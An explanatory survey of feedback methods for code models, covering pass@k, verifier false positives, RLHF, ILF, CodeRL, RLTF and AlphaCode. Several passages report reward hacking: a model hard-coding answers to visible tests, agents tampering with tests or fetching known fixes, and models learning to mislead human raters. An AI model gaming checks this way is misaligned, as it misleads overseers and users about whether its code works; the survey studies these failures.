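# Feedback for code models: from human judgment to tests, self-review and automated verifiers

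## What feedback does for a code model, and the terms used

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. The model's weights, a large set of internal numbers, determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex, an early code model, by further training GPT language models on 159 gigabytes of public Python files. Descendants of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

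Training of this kind teaches a model to continue code the way programmers on the internet do, mistakes included. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) point out that public code contains many bugs and security holes, and that it consists only of finished examples, so nothing in it penalises the errors the model itself tends to make. Feedback supplies that missing correction. It is any information about how good a program written by the model is: a programmer's comment, a compiler error, a test result, a score from another model. Experiments from 2021 onwards used people who explained or rated code. Test results later replaced much of this human feedback, along with automated judges and models that review code, sometimes their own. People then took on new roles, auditing the tests and, as users, providing reactions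 that developers could collect. The main difficulty of the subject is that all of these sources measure something close to what the person who asked for the code wanted, but not exactly that.

### Choosing, repairing and training

The simplest use of feedback is to choose among samples. A code model draws its tokens at random, so it writes a different program each time, and a developer can request a hundred programs and keep one that passes a check. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises, with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program was correct for 70.2% of the problems. Most of that gain depends on having a good check. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used tests to choose from 100 programs. It solved 44.5% when they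 had no tests and chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token.

Feedback can also guide a repair. The model receives the faulty program with information about the fault and writes a new version. A coding agent, which is a code model that works in steps, does this repeatedly as it reads files, runs commands, edits the project and runs it again. The compiler errors, crashes, outputs and test results it collects are called execution feedback.

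Choosing and repairing leave the weights alone, so the model is as likely to make the same mistake for the next user. Training on feedback changes them. Developers can gather programs that received good feedback and train the model to imitate them. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, each program earns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that programs with high rewards become more probable. The simplest reward for code, in the notation of Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, is a function of a program *x* and a task *t*:

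$$\text{EVAL}(x,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ passes every test for } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Compiler output or error messages could enter the reward as well.

### One faulty program and four sources of feedback

A small task makes the differences between sources concrete. It comes from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python exercises that Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected from crowdworkers. Each exercise has a brief description, a reference solution and three unit tests, a unit test being a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. This one asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, who used MBPP in an experiment on written human feedback, print a faulty attempt:

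```
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The function sorts the list and adds the first three items. Nothing in it deals with the word "positive".

The program follows the grammar of the language, so it compiles without errors. (Python also compiles a file, in a quick step before running it.) The program also runs without crashing on any list of numbers. This kind of feedback covers only grammar and crashes.

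The prompt also contained one test, which requires the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7] to give 37. The faulty program passes by adding 7, 10 and 20, because every number in the list is positive and the missing condition doesn't affect the result. This is a visible test, one the model may see while it works. The researchers put it in the prompt because MBPP's descriptions are sometimes ambiguous, and they kept the remaining tests hidden for grading.

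A repair that relies on a visible test can go wrong in the same way. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) includes a prompt about counting the ways to cover a 3-by-*n* board with dominoes. The program in the prompt passes the only test shown, correctly returning 3 for *n* = 2. For *n* = 1 it returns 1, although two-square dominoes cannot cover a board of three squares. The feedback in the prompt has to include both the fact that the code passes the test and the fact that it is wrong, but the test provides only the first.

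Whether a hidden test catches the fault in the sum program depends on the test's input. A tutorial exercise, w3resource's *Sum of Three Lowest Positives*, uses the same function name and the same first list, then adds two more lists, [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The right answer is 6 for both, but the faulty program returns 6 for the first and 3 for the second, so only the second exposes the fault. Any list with a negative number would also expose it. For example, [-5, 1, 2, 3] should give 6 but gives -2. When a test does fail, the feedback is only the expected and returned numbers, and the model still has to work out which line is wrong.

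The human annotator pointed out that the program added the smallest three numbers rather than the smallest three positive ones, and explained how to fix it, writing that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0". One line added before the sort fixes this by keeping only the items greater than zero.

A careful reader could also point out issues that a test of the returned value would miss. The faulty function sorts the caller's list in place, which changes its order for the rest of the program (the repaired version happens to sort a copy). The description also leaves open what should happen when a list has only two positive numbers. The repaired function adds the two, but whoever asked for it might have preferred an error message, and might not have considered the question until such a list turned up.

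### Counting successes with pass@k

Researchers need a way to count successes in order to compare models or tell whether feedback has improved one. For tasks such as translation, they long used BLEU, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference answer. BLEU works badly for code because a programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs overlapped heavily, and that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Austin and colleagues also saw little correlation between overlap and success. Both groups judged programs by running them against tests instead.

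The usual summary of such runs is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly *k* programs per task and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. The Codex researchers therefore drew a larger number *n* (200 in their case), counted the *c* programs that passed, and computed for each task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

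before averaging over tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs, out of the *n*, that contain no passing program. Subtracting it from one leaves the share that contain at least one.

Suppose a model writes 30 programs for the sum task and 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 27/30, or 10%. For pass@10, the fraction is (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28), or about 0.28, so pass@10 is about 72%. A shortcut that uses only the 10% success rate, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, gives 65%. The shortcut's estimate is too low on average, but the difference shrinks with more samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a pass@10 of about 0.94 for an example in which 50 of 200 programs pass. That is the shortcut's value; the exact formula gives 0.95.

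A pass@10 of 72% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe the measure as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the program. Someone who uses a code model as autocomplete sees one suggestion and has no oracle, so pass@1 is closer to their experience. Whatever the value of *k*, the formula counts programs that pass the tests, even if they are wrong. For example, the faulty sum program would count as a success if the list that sums to 37 were the only test.

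### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A verifier is any automatic check of whether code is correct, such as a test suite, a trained scorer, a judging agent or a proof checker. It can accept wrong code (a false positive) or reject correct code (a false negative). The faulty sum program is a false positive of the visible test. False negatives tend to come from tests that are stricter than the task requires. When Austin and colleagues cleaned up part of MBPP by hand, they found tests that required results in a certain order when the order did not matter, and tests that compared decimal numbers for exact equality, which can make a correct program fail because of harmless rounding.

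They also roughly estimated how common false positives were. For 50 MBPP tasks, they wrote harder tests aimed at cases the original ones had missed. Their model had solved 33 of the 50 under the original tests and 29 under both sets, so about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong, though the sample is small. One task was to delete the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No original test used a string with more than two of that character, and every program the model wrote deleted all occurrences.

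The harm from a given rate of false positives depends on the base rate, meaning how often the model's attempts are correct to begin with. Take a check that accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, and run it on 1,000 attempts:

| Attempts that are correct | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Chance that an accepted program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 71% |
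| 2% | 20 | 98 | 17% |

The check is equally strict in both rows, but most of the programs it accepts on the harder task are wrong because the model writes many more wrong programs there. To bring the 17% back up to 71%, the check would have to accept only about 0.8% of wrong programs, a twelvefold improvement. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one accepted program is correct, but it doesn't change the proportion of accepted programs that are correct. Developers have the most reason to draw hundreds of samples on tasks where few attempts succeed, so heavy sampling and weak tests combine poorly. An average rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In the string task, the original tests accepted all of the model's wrong programs, and a selector that relied on them would have had no correct program to choose.

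In selection, a false negative does less harm than a false positive because another correct sample may still pass, unless the test rejects every correct solution. In training, the effects of both errors last longer because the model learns from them. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, notes that false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour.

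### Rewards from people, and reward hacking

Some of what people want from code, such as readability or a pleasant web page, is hard to check with tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgments into a reward in four steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People compare the answers and mark which one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the usual formulation the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of two points corresponds to about 88%.
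4. Developers train the original model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning uses far more judgments than people could supply one by one. It can only be as good as the choices it learned from. A rater who tried the list that sums to 37 would get the same answer from the faulty sum program and the repaired one, and might well prefer the faulty one because it is shorter. A comparison also records only which program is better, not why, so it carries less information than a comment. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward directly, which makes steps two and three unnecessary.

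Either kind of reward invites reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developer intended. In the sum task, a function that always returned 37 would earn the reward. The Qwen Team treat reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives arise from gaps in the tests, as with the program that didn't handle negative numbers, while in reward hacking the agent exploits a shortcut, such as fetching the known fix from the internet. In 2021, Austin and colleagues recorded a program that took a similar shortcut. The task was to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, and the prompt showed all three tests, in which 383 was the only Woodall number. The model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Such programs were rare, and the experiment didn't reward the model for passing the tests.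 When passing does earn a reward, training makes whatever earned it more probable, so a shortcut that first appears by chance can become more common.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* proposes judging a feedback signal by three qualities. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply in the quantity that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness is whether its judgments stay reliable on varied and hostile inputs, and as training keeps pushing the model towards a higher score. According to the Qwen Team, most existing signals have two of the three.

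Unit tests, on this account, are scalable and relatively robust but check only a small part of the intent. In the Codex evaluation, 200 programs were sampled for each of 164 problems, 32,800 in total. With an average of 7.7 tests per problem, that comes to about 250,000 test runs, more than any team of readers could match. Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Review by human experts is faithful and robust but does not scale.

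These ratings are coarse. The one for tests needs the qualifier "relatively", since the same paper documents agents that tampered with the tests. The rating for human review assumes an expert with enough time, unlike the rater who tries one list and moves on. Faithfulness is also limited because, as the Qwen Team observe, people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. Better tests or better readers would not remove this limit. Before anyone could write a test for a list with two positive numbers, the person who set the sum task would have to decide what the answer should be.

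## People as the first source of feedback, 2021 to 2023

### Judging code by its text, by eye and by running it

To correct a code model, developers first needed a way to tell its good programs from its bad ones. Around 2021, most research groups did this by comparing the text of the generated code with reference solutions. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists the measures that 13 code-generation projects reported between 2016 and 2022. Ten used BLEU, a text-overlap score from machine translation, and only four ran the generated code.

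BLEU counts how many short runs of tokens in the generated text also occur in a reference answer, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The faulty sum program lacks only one line of the repaired version, so it would score well with the repaired version as the reference. *CodeBLEU* was an attempt to adapt BLEU to programs. As Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe it, the score averages four parts: plain token overlap, overlap with extra weight on the programming language's keywords, similarity of grammatical structure, and similarity in how data moves between variables.

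In its original evaluation, *CodeBLEU* (2020) reports correlations with human scores of 0.97 to 0.98 on three tasks, against 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU. A high correlation across systems of very different quality does not guarantee that a score ranks two similar systems correctly. Evtikhiev and Sokolov examined such close comparisons. Twelve developers graded one-line Python answers to programming questions from 0 to 4, according to how much each would help solve the problem. When two models differed by less than five points on a 100-point scale, none of the six similarity scores studied, including CodeBLEU, identified with 95% certainty which model people preferred. On a second dataset, of rigidly structured classes describing video game cards, a gap of two points was enough. Researchers had been claiming progress based on smaller differences than these.

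Similarity scores were meant to approximate human grading, which was too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model. Even this study collected only about 4.5 grades per one-line answer. Earlier research had estimated that a stable score for a single answer required 15 grades, so the researchers compared whole models rather than individual answers.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues argued that code should be judged by running it, because a similarity score cannot account for the huge number of programs that behave exactly like the reference. Their main argument was that programmers already judge code this way. In test-driven development, a team turns its requirements into tests before it writes the program, and the program succeeds when it passes them. Few organisations go that far, but most make new code pass tests before they add it to a project. This is a good argument for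 tests as a minimum but a weaker one for tests alone, since many of the same organisations also have a colleague read the code.

Someone must also write the tests, and some kinds of output have none. The Codex team trained a version of the model to do the reverse task of reading a function and writing its docstring, the short description that programmers place at the top. No program could check these descriptions, so the researchers graded them by hand, accepting a description only if it specified the function accurately and uniquely. They graded only 10 samples for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, compared with 200 in the automatic evaluation of code. About 20% of the descriptions were correct. The most common errors were leaving out an important detail, such as rounding to two decimal places, and using the function's name to invent a different problem.

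### What Copilot's acceptance data measured

GitHub Copilot added the reactions of programmers at work as a new source of human judgment. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from users of the free technical preview with about four weeks of their usage records. The researchers, all at GitHub, focused on the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept into their file. The rate was 27%, and the average respondent accepted 504 of the 1,872 suggestions they saw in the period.

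Copilot also recorded whether users kept the suggestions they accepted. The average user had left 64% of them unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. Including lightly edited suggestions raises the ten-minute figure to 76%.

Survey respondents rated how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for perceived productivity. Of all the usage measures, the acceptance rate correlated best with this score, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24, and accounted for only about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer then rewrites it. They also note that accepted text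 soon becomes part of the user's own code, so users may no longer connect later changes with Copilot.

The records did not show whether the code was correct. A user could accept the faulty sum program, leave it unchanged and never discover the problem, and it would count as a success on every measure. Rejections were equally hard to interpret, because the suggestion might have been wrong or the programmer might have wanted something else. Acceptance rates also varied with when people worked. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, and people accepted fewer when they programmed outside their usual times.

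Ziegler and colleagues warned against treating the acceptance rate as a goal. Copilot could cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves in turn, which would turn one acceptance into two without helping anyone. They thought the rate suitable for comparing small changes to a model, but advised against making it the only measure of quality. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) treats acceptance more favourably, as a sign of productivity, and reports that the rate was still rising after six months as users became used to the tool. The rate would also rise if users checked suggestions less carefully, and acceptance figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

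The Codex researchers had already named over-reliance as a main risk, especially for novices, because the model's suggestions could look right without doing the task. They also worried that a capable model trained on approval might learn to write code that looks good even to a careful reader but does something harmful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) later addressed this danger. The GitHub study used acceptance only to monitor a product, and companies began using user behaviour as a training signal later.

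### What general RLHF did for code

The best-known use of human feedback in 2022 was to train general assistants, and it involved very little code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked its outputs to supply the data for a reward model. OpenAI sorted customers' requests into ten categories, including brainstorming, chat and summarisation, but none for programming. Code made up a tiny minority of the training data, and contractors were told to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge.

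InstructGPT nevertheless became better at answering questions about code. In one example, the prompt contains a function that computes binomial coefficients and asks what the list named C is for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, as though continuing an exam paper. InstructGPT explained that the list stores values as the function runs, although Ouyang and colleagues note that its answer was not quite correct. They chose the prompt to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure the ability systematically. The example suggests that the model had learned to answer questions and that this carried over to code, but it provides no evidence that human rankings had made the model's programs more correct.

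Anthropic ran a more direct test. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied their usual RLHF procedure, based on conversations in ordinary language, to models with extra training on Python. The crowdworkers were not asked to test the models' programming ability, and most probably had little programming experience, so the feedback contained almost no code. On HumanEval, the smaller models became worse and the larger ones better. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, improved at every number of samples tested, but the gain was modest. Putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

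RLHF also did not fix a problem that the Codex researchers had documented. When a prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse programs than it could have, and the gap grew with model size. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their RLHF models did no better than the models they had started from.

The quality of the judgments was another limit. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, and people who don't click a link to check it are unlikely to run a program.

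Neither company tried RLHF with experienced programmers comparing code in these experiments, so the results don't show what it could do. Chen, Tworek and colleagues had sketched such a scheme in 2021, in which people would label programs as correct and helpful with the help of automated tests and formal verification tools (software that proves properties of a program). The researchers expected the labellers to need these tools because most people find it very hard to write code without bugs.

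### Explaining the fault

Besides ranking or rejecting a program, a programmer can tell the model how to fix it. In 2021, Austin and colleagues tested this kind of feedback by having people help a model with 50 MBPP tasks through conversation. Participants could give up to four one-sentence hints, which could mention names from the code but not include large pieces of it. Without hints, the model solved 30% of the tasks with a single sample. One hint raised this to 55%, and four raised it to over 65%. A single hint helped more than letting the model draw five samples, and with human help the model solved 10 tasks that it had been unable to solve at all.

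Some of the hints explained intent that the task description had left out. One task asked for the most common words in a dictionary, but it could be inferred only from the tests that the answer should contain exactly four, in descending order of frequency. The model did not infer this from the tests in its prompt, so a person told it to sort, reverse and shorten the list. Longer conversations were less reliable, because the model lost track of earlier versions and responded poorly when someone asked it to go back to one.

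Hints like these help the model with one program but not with later ones. To make the benefit last, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues proposed a five-step method in March 2023 called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF).

1. The code model writes programs for a set of tasks, and the researchers keep the ones that fail the tests.
2. People explain in words what is wrong with a failed program and how to fix it.
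3. A second model reads the task, the failed program and the explanation, and writes repaired versions.
4. The tests run again, and only repairs that pass all of them remain.
5. The code model trains on the task descriptions paired with these repairs. It never sees the explanations, and needs none when it later writes code for users.

The researchers use a second model because they assume that explaining a fault takes less work than repairing it, since a repair may involve reading documentation, reorganising the code and testing it.

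The mathematical justification starts from an ideal source of programs for each task *t*, which favours those with a high reward *R*:

$$\pi_t^*(x)\propto e^{\beta R(x,t)}$$

*x* is a program, and β sets how strongly the ideal source favours programs with high reward. In this experiment *R* is the test result, 1 or 0, so passing multiplies a program's weight by e^β. Training the code model to imitate programs drawn from the ideal source brings it as close as possible to that source, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). But nobody can draw from the ideal source directly, and a model that always fails a task produces no passing programs to imitate. Explanation and repair provide a substitute source, *q*, that produces passing programs more often. In the full theory, each program from *q* is weighted in proportion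 to π*/*q* to correct for the difference between the two sources. The experiment used a simpler rule and picked one passing repair at random for each task.

### The experiment and its cost

The code model was CodeGen-Mono, an openly available model with 6.1 billion parameters. It wrote 30 programs for each of the 974 MBPP tasks, and on about 321 tasks all 30 failed. Workers hired through the annotation company Surge AI saw up to ten failed programs per task and chose one that looked fairly easy to fix. They wrote one to four sentences about what was wrong and how to fix it, without quoting whole lines of code, and then fixed the program themselves with as few edits as possible. The researchers kept an annotation if the fixed program passed the tests, they judged the explanation correct, and the edits were small compared with the length of the program.

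This left 195 sets of failed program, explanation and human repair. On average, each cost $23 and took 27 minutes, although the quickest tenth took four minutes or less and the slowest tenth at least 43. Together they cost about $4,500 and took about 88 hours, not counting anything the researchers discarded. At the same rate, annotating all 32,800 programs in the Codex evaluation would cost about $750,000 and take one person more than seven years of full-time work. An explanation without a repair would be cheaper, but would still cost far more than an automatic test.

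Chen, Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether CodeGen used the explanations. Given the right explanation, it repaired a program on 2.0% of attempts, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 13.8% of tasks. When the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each belonged to a different task, these rates fell to 0.4% and 4.0%. The model was using the content, but not well enough to produce much training data, so the researchers trained a copy of CodeGen to make repairs, using only 44 of the annotated sets. On 128 other tasks, each of which the original model had failed 30 times, 19% of the copy's repairs passed, and at least one passed for 61% of the tasks. This gave the researchers 78 programs for the last step.

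The researchers then trained fresh copies of CodeGen on different kinds of data and tested them on 100 separate MBPP tasks.

| What the code model trained on | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own comments (one example in its prompt) | 19% | 55% |
| The same, with two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |
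| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| The repair model's programs, from human comments (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

A gain of ten points from 78 short programs is large. The comparison with human repairs is less decisive, because a three-point difference on 100 tasks is small and the two methods tie at pass@10. Still, the repair model's programs were at least about as useful for training as the ones people wrote. The paper undercounts the feedback needed for this result. It reports 122 pieces, 44 for the repair model and 78 for the final training set, but people had to explain faults in all 128 tasks to obtain those 78 successes, so the method used 172 pieces (44 plus 128).

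Training on reference solutions worked less well than training on repairs, even though the reference solutions were correct, and it lowered pass@1 below that of the model without this training. The researchers suspect that these programs were too unlike CodeGen's own. To check, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. They found more programs with very high perplexity among the reference solutions than among either kind of repair. A repair changes only the broken parts of a program the model wrote, so training on it needs to change the model less.

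### Why the human comments did better, and where they failed

The researchers read 50 comments from each source. Human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. Across the full dataset, human comments were also nearly three times as long, at 69 words against 24. None of the human comments in the sample was irrelevant, while 8% of InstructGPT's had nothing to do with the fault. Another 14% of InstructGPT's comments found nothing to correct, although all the programs had failed their tests, and others only restated the task.

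One program had to find the angle of a complex number given in two parts, but it joined the parts with a comma instead of a plus sign. The annotator pointed out this error, while InstructGPT recommended a different function. InstructGPT wrote only "The function works as intended" about another faulty program, which had to count repeated items in a list.

The comparison was not entirely even. The researchers had already removed incorrect human comments, so the absence of irrelevant ones partly reflects this filtering. They did not filter InstructGPT's comments, and its repairs often passed the tests even when the comment was wrong. InstructGPT also wrote the repairs in its half of the experiment, while a trained copy of CodeGen wrote them in the human half. Some of the difference between 25% and 36% may therefore come from which model wrote the repairs, particularly since CodeGen seemed to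 learn best from programs close to its own. Giving both sets of comments to the same repair model would have isolated their value.

The more bugs a human explanation covered, the less often the repair model produced a passing program. The researchers suggest breaking such explanations into steps and applying them one at a time. This difficulty matters for larger software because the experiment avoided hard cases. MBPP tasks suit beginners, and the workers were told to choose a program that was easy to fix.

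ILF used people's comments to identify what to change in a program and tests to determine what the model would imitate. Tests selected the failed programs, checked the human repairs, filtered the repair model's output and graded the final model. ILF could therefore miss errors that the tests did not catch. If every program for a task was wrong but passed, as happened with the string task in the 2021 MBPP study, no annotator would see any of them. An annotator might also point out that a function reordered the caller's list, but a repair that ignored the remark could still pass and enter the training set.

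Chen, Scheurer and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as language models improved, and thought developers might soon automate the comments partly or completely. Their data give some support to this. Using InstructGPT's comments from more tasks, up to 200, brought only modest gains and never matched the human result, so the quality of the comments and repairs limited the results more than their number did. Many of InstructGPT's failures were also basic, such as not noticing a bug, and a stronger model could be expected to overcome them. The annotators did better partly because they had to produce a repair that passed the tests, which let them find out when a diagnosis was wrong. A model that could run code could do the same. They gave no date for their forecast, and it proved right only gradually. In experiments later in 2023, human comments were still more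 useful than GPT-4's for repairing programs, but by 2024 specially trained models were finding more bugs than paid human reviewers.

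## Test results as a training reward, 2022 to 2026

ILF used tests at almost every step, but people still had to explain each fault. Other researchers were already training code models on test results without explanations. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from the software company Salesforce, was an early and influential attempt. Training on test results was difficult because a test run gives one result for a whole program, while training adjusts the probability of each token, and CodeRL had to solve this problem.

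### From a test run to a score for each token

The CodeRL team used APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites with about 21 tests per problem, and kept half of the problems for the final evaluation. Their model, a version of CodeT5 with 770 million parameters, first learned to imitate reference solutions. It then wrote its own programs, and the researchers ran each one against the tests and gave it one of four rewards.

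| Outcome of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

The researchers set these values by hand. The faulty sum program would earn +1.0 if every test used only positive numbers, and −0.3 if one test list contained a negative number.

Raw rewards like these can make training unstable, so the method subtracts a baseline program's reward from the sample's. The model writes the baseline for the same problem by always taking its most probable next token. If the sample fails a test (−0.3) and the baseline crashes (−0.6), the difference is +0.3, and training makes the sample more probable even though it is wrong. This is deliberate, because the model solved only about 2% of the evaluation problems and would have had little to learn from if training made only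 correct programs more probable.

The last step spreads this difference over the tokens. One extra space can make a Python program fail to compile, and giving every token the same blame would also discourage the parts that were right. Le and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller model to read a problem and a program and predict which of the four outcomes would follow. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a critic. It produces probabilities, unlike the critic models of later years, which write comments on code. For a sampled program *W* with tokens *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, a baseline program *W*ᵇ and a problem description *D*, the weights move in the direction

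$$\big(r(W)-r(W^{b})\big)\sum_t \hat q_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_{1:t-1},D)$$

Here *r* is the reward and θ is the model's weights. The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make token *w*ₜ more probable. q̂ₜ is the probability that the critic assigns, at that token, to the outcome that occurred. If a program crashes because of its fifth line, a good critic gives a crash a low probability during the first four lines and a high one afterwards, so training penalizes the early lines only slightly. It may still penalize the lines after the fault too heavily.

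The researchers tested the parts separately. The table gives the share of the 5,000 evaluation problems that the model solved with one program.

| Training after the first round of imitation | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00% |
| More imitation of reference solutions | 1.50% |
| Test rewards alone | 1.64% |
| Imitation and test rewards, no baseline program | 1.36% |
| Imitation and test rewards, same score for every token | 1.62% |
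| Imitation and test rewards, with baseline and critic | 2.20% |

The full method improved on the starting model by 0.2 percentage points, or about 10 problems in 5,000. Most other versions of the training made the model worse. The critic and the baseline mattered in this set-up, but the experiment gave little reason to think that test rewards would greatly improve code models.

CodeRL gained more from using tests while it generated programs. Problem descriptions often include a few example tests. If some programs passed these, the system kept promising opening sections from them and had the model write new endings. If none passed, it gave a failed program and its error type to a model trained to repair programs. With 1,000 programs per problem, these steps raised the share of problems with at least one correct program from 17.8% to 21.0%. Programs passed the example tests noticeably more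 often than the hidden tests, so some of the programs whose openings were reused were wrong.

### Using the location of an error

Python usually reports a line number when a program crashes, but CodeRL's reward ignored it. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used the line number to decide which tokens to penalize. For errors that point to a line, such as an undefined name or a position beyond the end of a list, an extra penalty of −0.3 applies only to the tokens on that line. For errors that concern the whole program, such as running out of time, it applies to every token. The researchers ignored a few other types, including bad indentation, because the reported line does not reliably show the cause. They also scaled up the penalty for a single line so that it would weigh as much as one applied to the whole program.

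A program that runs but returns a wrong answer has no line number to offer. For these programs RLTF added partial credit:

$$R=-0.3+1.3\times\frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests passed}+\text{tests failed}}$$

The faulty sum program returns the right answer for two of the three lists in the w3resource exercise, so partial credit gives it about +0.57, while CodeRL's scheme gives it −0.3. Partial credit distinguishes a nearly correct program from an entirely wrong one, but it also gives a high reward for handling the easy cases. In this example, the only hard case is the one the word "positive" was meant to cover.

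RLTF also updated its training data as the model changed. A copy of the model with the latest weights kept writing new programs, which replaced the oldest ones in a store of 6,400. CodeRL had learned from programs collected beforehand, which became less like what the model would write as training went on.

With the same 770-million-parameter model, pass@1 on APPS rose from 1.30% with imitation alone to 1.45% with the full method, and pass@1000 rose from 17.8% to 19.9%. The larger 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model improved from 1.64% to 2.04% at pass@1. These figures are hard to compare with CodeRL's because changing the sampling settings shifted scores by about as much as the improvements under study. When Liu and colleagues ran the released CodeRL model with their own settings, its pass@1 was lower than the published figure and its pass@5 was higher.

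After RLTF training, fewer programs crashed or failed to compile, and more passed. The share that ran but failed a test also rose, because some programs that would previously have crashed now ran to the end and returned a wrong answer. Line numbers helped the model with errors that could be traced to a specific line, but mistakes in logic remained difficult.

### Filtering and ranking many samples

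Tests also help a system choose among the programs it samples. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an extreme case from DeepMind. For each programming-contest problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++, but could submit only ten for grading by hidden tests.

It narrowed them down in two stages. First, it ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, which removed more than 99%. That could still leave thousands of programs, many of which behaved identically despite having different code. Second, a separate model wrote new test inputs, without the correct outputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs tend to behave alike while incorrect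 ones can fail in many ways.

With a million samples and both stages, the largest model solved 34.2% of the 117 validation problems, compared with 21.0% with a thousand samples. Each further gain of similar size required multiplying the number of samples, so the compute needed grows quickly. In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode placed on average in about the top 54% of participants.

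For 92% of problems, the largest model generated at least one program that passed the example tests, but it solved far fewer. Part of the difference comes from the limit of ten submissions, and on some problems none of the million programs was correct. But passing the example tests was also weak evidence that a program was correct, because each problem had only 1.5 of them on average.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, looked at what to do when a user supplies no tests at all. Their answer was to have the same model write both the programs and the tests, including the expected outputs. Such tests are often wrong, so the method does not simply pick the program that passes the most of them. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by

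$$\text{number of programs in the group}\times\text{number of tests they pass}$$

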